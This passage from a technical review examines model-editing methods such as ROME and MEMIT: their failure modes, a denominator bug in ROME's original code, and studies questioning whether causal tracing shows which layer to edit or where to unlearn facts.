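He and colleagues also found that the edited answer can replace the right one. For example, if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" when the question asks for a country. When layer 5 was edited, this error blocked about 30% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, compared with 3% in the unedited model. The original answer to an edited fact was still among the model's ten most likely predictions in 46% of cases. He and colleagues suggest that ROME doesn't erase the old association but adds a stronger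 signal that competes with it. Meng and colleagues had not tested such questions systematically, but they had described the Loch Lomond text as showing compositionality, the ability to combine facts. These results suggest that such successes are uncommon.

In a later study, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far an inserted fact behaves like a belief. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They then gave the model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and challenged the false claims directly. AlphaEdit, which is newer than ROME and also edits weights directly, performed poorly on both tests. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true often succeeded, though it also gave the model far more material to learn from. These results are only indirect evidence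 about ROME, but they suggest that later editors haven't solved the problem.

### Many edits and an error in the code

Meng and colleagues described ROME as a research tool for editing one fact at a time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At first almost every new edit worked, but the models became steadily less accurate on neighbouring facts and began to lose earlier edits. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits in, a single edit would make the model lose nearly all of the earlier edits and the ability to do ordinary language tasks. They called this collapse a fundamental feature of ROME.

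Two months later, two of the same researchers traced the collapse to the original code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it mixed two versions of the key. In the published formula, k* is always the average over prefixes. In two places, the code used the key from the prompt without a prefix, written k₀ here:

```
published:  Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)
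code:       Λ = (v* − Wk₀) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k₀)
```

The published denominator is always positive if C is invertible and k* isn't zero. The denominator in the original code can come close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous. Using the averaged key throughout removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, the overall score was 80.2 with the corrected code and 57.5 with the original. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, the two versions scored almost the same (89.2 and 89.4), so the error doesn't explain ROME's good results in the 2022 paper.

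Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same error and explained why it affects only some facts. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits involved a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token's key is very different from the keys of later tokens, so k₀ barely overlaps with C⁻¹k*. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits and 9.60 for normal ones. One such edit could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000.

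The corrected code prevented this damage, but only 5% of its edits to these subjects in GPT-2 XL worked on the original prompt. Adding random text before the prompt raised this to 100%, because the subject was no longer the first token, though only 17% of paraphrases followed the edit. Long series of edits still cause gradual damage. In the GPT-J tests by Gupta and colleagues, the corrected code's neighbourhood score fell from 80.6 for single edits to 59.5 after 5,000 edits in a row.

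## Does locating a fact tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where ROME should edit, then took the success of those edits as evidence for the tracing results. Both steps assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model retrieves it. Later experiments mostly support this assumption for the choice of token, but much less for the choice of layer.

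### The link in the averages

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, close to the tracing peaks at layers 15 and 17. At earlier or later tokens, edits failed on paraphrases, changed other subjects, or both.

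Their edits to late attention weights seem to support the same conclusion, since the model learned the edited sentence by rote. The method, AttnEdit, fine-tunes layer 33 and limits how much each weight can change. After AttnEdit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model completed the original prompt with "Rome". But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model called it a symbol of France and went on to mention Paris. After a ROME edit, the model called the tower the symbol of Rome and, in another text, placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica.

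The edits in this comparison differ in method as well as module. Constrained fine-tuning also generalized poorly when Meng and colleagues applied it to MLP weights, so some of the rote repetition may come from fine-tuning rather than from editing attention.

The sweep over layers is limited in a different way because it compares averages. Tracing effects and edit success can both peak in the middle layers on average, even if a particular fact's trace doesn't help predict the best layer for editing that fact.

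### A test on individual facts

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the link between where a fact is stored and where editing works holds for individual facts. Their traces of GPT-J suggested that the model stores many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT successfully edit the model. For example, some facts had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If a fact's location matters for editing, an edit at layer 6 should work less well on those facts.

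Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J gets right and used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They then compared two measures for each fact and layer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when they restore the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, at whichever token gives the largest effect. The rewrite score is the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

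```
rewrite score = (P after edit − P before edit) / (1 − P before edit)
```

For example, an edit that raises the new answer from 2% to 51% scores 0.5.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, and found no positive correlation at any layer.

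In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The results were similar on zsRE questions, in GPT-2 XL, and with another way of locating facts, which sets MLP outputs to zero and measures how much of the correct answer's probability is lost. Hase and colleagues also considered whether facts might be so spread out that an edit at any layer changes part of them. To check, they examined the 74 facts whose strong effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

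### Edits that resemble tracing

Replacing a fact differs from causal tracing in several ways, so Hase and colleagues also tried four tasks that are closer to it. In the original task, the model might learn that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The other tasks use the same prompt:

- **Tracing Reversal** teaches the model to give the answer that it gives when the subject is noisy.
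- **Fact Erasure** makes the correct answer, Spain, less likely.
- **Fact Amplification** makes Spain more likely.
- **Fact Forcing** adds noise to the subject and teaches the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

Fact Forcing is the closest to tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and try to bring back the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that the regressions explain, for ROME and for constrained fine-tuning of five neighbouring layers:

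| Task | ROME: layer only | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning: layer only | Fine-tuning: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the fact | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, comes from Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute this gain to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other tasks. Even for Fact Forcing, they found that always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

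They leave open why the gain is so small. One likely reason is that tracing can only restore a vector the model produced in the clean run, whereas an edit can produce any vector that leads to the desired answer. So a layer that normally contributes little to a fact may still supply the answer after an edit.

### Did the high scores hide a link?

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Scores varied so little across the other eight layers that tracing had almost nothing to explain there, and the last layer dominates the regression. The reported errors imply a total variance of about 0.10. If eight layers scored about 0.98 and the last scored near zero, the differences between layers alone would produce a variance of about 0.095. So the 94.7% of variance explained by layer mostly reflects ROME's failure at the last layer and shows little about how to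 choose among the others.

Paraphrase scores give a better test because the layer explains much less of their variance. For ROME, the layer alone explained 27.9%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, leaving plenty of variance that tracing could have explained but didn't. Even the gain of 2.4 points may not help in choosing a layer, since the regression lets the relationship differ from layer to layer and a stronger tracing effect could go with a worse edit. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the average had a somewhat negative correlation with tracing at most layers. The high rewrite scores make the layer seem more important than it is, but they don't account for the weak link with tracing.

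The best layer to edit also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift by checking whether the edited model still assigned high probability to descriptions of the subject that it had generated before the edit. On this measure, editing later layers generally worked better than editing early ones, the reverse of the trend on most other measures.

### Token, module and layer

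Editing a fact requires choosing a token, a module and a layer. Hase and colleagues dispute only that causal tracing helps choose the layer. They accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average when applied at that token. They add that testing individual facts would give stronger evidence about the token as well.

Tracing alone wasn't enough to decide which module to edit, because both MLP and attention modules can have large effects. According to Hase and colleagues, editing experiments were needed to show that MLP weights were the better choice. Their own experiments edited only MLP weights, so they don't test this choice.

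Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed at layers where a fact doesn't seem to be stored because many layers could store the fact and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override information that the model gathers at several others. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLP layers are interchangeable. If that conjecture is right, a fact's trace shouldn't predict which middle layer is best for editing it, and the result is less surprising than Hase and colleagues suggest. But ROME's high rewrite scores extended from layer 1 to layer 25 of GPT-J, well beyond the middle.

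Meng and colleagues based their conjecture partly on a study of layer swaps by Zhao and colleagues. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite point, that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model, so they find their own explanation surprising. The difference may depend on which layers are swapped and how far they move.

If the same edit works at many layers, its success at layer 18 is weak evidence that the original fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing bear on different questions. Tracing may still correctly identify which states carry a fact, but editing can't confirm this in the way Meng and colleagues had hoped.

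### Edits at random locations

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this kind of evidence on truthfulness rather than individual facts. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs makes the model's answers more truthful.

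Intervening with fixed vectors worked much better on the selected heads than on random sets of 16 heads, where it often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained on pairs of true and false answers. With these stronger edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five matched the full fine-tuning even though none of the five had an accurate classifier.

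Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit by itself is little or no evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Meng and colleagues' sweep partly addresses this objection because it compares many locations. However, the selected heads lost their advantage when Wang and Veitch used a better edit, so a location can look unsuitable only because the editing method is weak. The same could be true of AttnEdit. Wang and Veitch's result may not carry over to ROME, though, because truthfulness is a much broader target than one fact and they had thousands of training pairs.

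### Models with other architectures

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) made a similar comparison in Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor MLP modules. Tracing with swapped subjects instead of noise, it found an early site at the last subject token. ROME worked across a range of early and middle layers and in any of three weight matrices, which Sen Sharma and colleagues say matches Hase and colleagues' observations. Location still mattered to some extent, since generalization dropped after about layer 43 for two of the matrices. That drop was consistent with an experiment that blocked the matrices' contributions. In Mamba, the tracing and blocking experiments helped identify a broad region for editing, but not one best layer.

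Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing and editing in models that start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. They applied MEMIT to four layers at a time, moving up through two such models, and compared the edits' success with the tracing effects in the same layers. The rank correlation was .98 in LLaDA but only .33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers with much weaker tracing effects. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so faulty tracing probably doesn't explain Dream's low correlation.

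The .98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages over many facts rather than the best layer for each fact. But it shows that the averages can match very well in one model and poorly in another. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers for each model by testing edits directly. The best range was layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 8B and layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B, both ordinary GPT-style models.

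They also found an exception in DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, where tracing did not predict which token to edit. The tracing effect was strongest at the first subject token, but 91% of edits at the last subject token worked, compared with 62% at the first.

Some researchers no longer trace a model before editing it. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements, for example so that confessing to a mistake demonstrates "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability". They used the default layer in EasyEdit, a library of editing methods, and noted that this removed the need for causal tracing. But a layer that works for facts may not be the best one for moral judgements.

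### Locating the lookup instead of the output

A more detailed account of how a model recalls facts may give better guidance on where to edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages of recall. MLP layers first look up information about the subject, and other components later extract the answer from it. They argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to pick out components from the extraction stage because these methods measure only effects on the output. Editing those components could stop the model from giving an athlete's sport in one kind of prompt while leaving the sport encoded in its hidden states.

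They looked for the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. For facts about athletes, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact's answers are too varied for this method, so they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then chose the MLP layers that most strongly influenced the answer through those components.

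Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the chosen parts of each model, allowing the same number of weights to change for the main localization methods and for a random selection. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model. They tested the edited models with the original prompts and with multiple-choice questions. In another test, they retrained the edited model on half of the original facts and checked whether it recovered the other half.

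Editing the lookup layers made the old answers harder to recover in both tests and caused fewer side effects. Choosing components by causal tracing or similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model, consistent with Hase and colleagues' doubts. But the successful edits were in MLP layers that add information about the subject, much as Meng and colleagues had proposed. The results therefore support their account of recall more than they support causal tracing as a way to locate it.

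Guo and colleagues also had a different goal. They tried to remove the old answer, while Hase and colleagues mainly measured how likely the new one became. Removal is harder, and the location of the edit may matter more for it. Tracing didn't help in Hase and colleagues' Fact Erasure task, but they didn't test whether the erased fact could return after retraining.

It is hard to judge any of these methods without knowing where a model really stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the location themselves. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

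Boglioni and colleagues then tried to erase some of these people's details from the models. Existing methods often suppressed the details in the models' answers, but they targeted the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When they restricted a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the details much more robustly. This is good evidence that knowing the right location can help erase information. But the weights in this experiment were scattered at random and known in advance, and a model trained in the usual way may not store a fact in a well-defined set of weights.
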